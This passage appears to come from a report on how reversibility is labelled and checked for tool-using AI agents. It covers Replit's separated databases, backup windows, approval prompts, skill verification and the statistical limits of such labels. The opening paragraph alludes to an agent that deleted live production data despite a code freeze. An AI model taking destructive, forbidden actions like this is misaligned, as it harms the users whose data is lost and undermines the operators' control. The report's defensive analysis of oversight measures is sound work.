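Replit's response relied more on permissions. According to SaaStr, new apps get separate databases for development and production, and the agent can reach only the development database by default. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, and required the agent to consult Replit's documentation so that it would describe recovery options correctly. SaaStr noted that users still had no way to enforce a code freeze. Of these changes, the separate databases are the easiest for a verifier to use, because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, whatever it intends.

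According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan can restore a production database to any moment in the past seven days, and those on the Pro and Teams plans to any moment in the past 28. Downgrading from Pro to Core shortens the period to seven days, so it can make a deletion from two weeks ago permanent. A list of destructive actions could easily omit the downgrade because it doesn't change any data. Replit also warns that restoring the database doesn't restore the app's code, so a customer who restores only one of them may end up with incompatible code and data.

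Standards and research prototypes mostly rely on asking a person. Under the MCP specification, a tool's own marks are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested asks for approval before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves other calls to the client's existing rules. Metere objects that people who have to approve every irreversible call soon approve them all without reading. He proposes verifying *skills* (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads) before use. An agent with an unverified skill has to ask before every irreversible call. Once a trusted reviewer has vouched for the skill, the agent may make the irreversible calls on the skill's declared list without asking. His highest level of verification, which he calls aspirational, requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within that list.

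Published documents show little about how reversibility is checked in AI agents that use software tools. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources on agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37 sources, points at which someone could stop it in six, and means of recovery in two. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that developers may have controls they don't describe in public, but an outside verifier can't rely on those.

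### How far is a declared class from a guarantee?

In the guaranteed-safe framework, a tool's class is an assumption in the world model about what the tool does and what can undo it. The specification is a rule such as "never make an R4 call without approval", and the verifier looks up the class. Waghmare and Sufi tested this last step with 738 checks of whether their program assigns the class that its rules prescribe, and it passed all of them. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks don't test whether the rules are true.

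The chance that at least one label is wrong grows with the number of different tools an agent uses in a session. If each label independently has a 95% chance of being cautious enough, the chance that all the labels are cautious enough for an agent that uses 20 different tools is about 36%.

Even a correct reversibility label covers only the effects its author chose to include. In the Git tests, "the same state" meant the same files and current commit, but not the same log of past positions. If a database change also triggers an automatic email, restoring the saved value won't unsend the email, and the change's label will be wrong unless somebody knew about the trigger.

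The classes also leave out probability. They describe only what a successful call does, so archiving could count as R1 despite its 2% risk of permanent loss. An operator can measure this risk by testing restores. If 300 independent tests all succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Waghmare and Sufi mostly tested two files or databases per situation. Even if those were independent samples, success on both would show with the same confidence only that the command works more than 22% of the time. The tests must also include restores after a colleague has made changes, since an undo command can work on every untouched file and still erase a shared file that someone else has changed.
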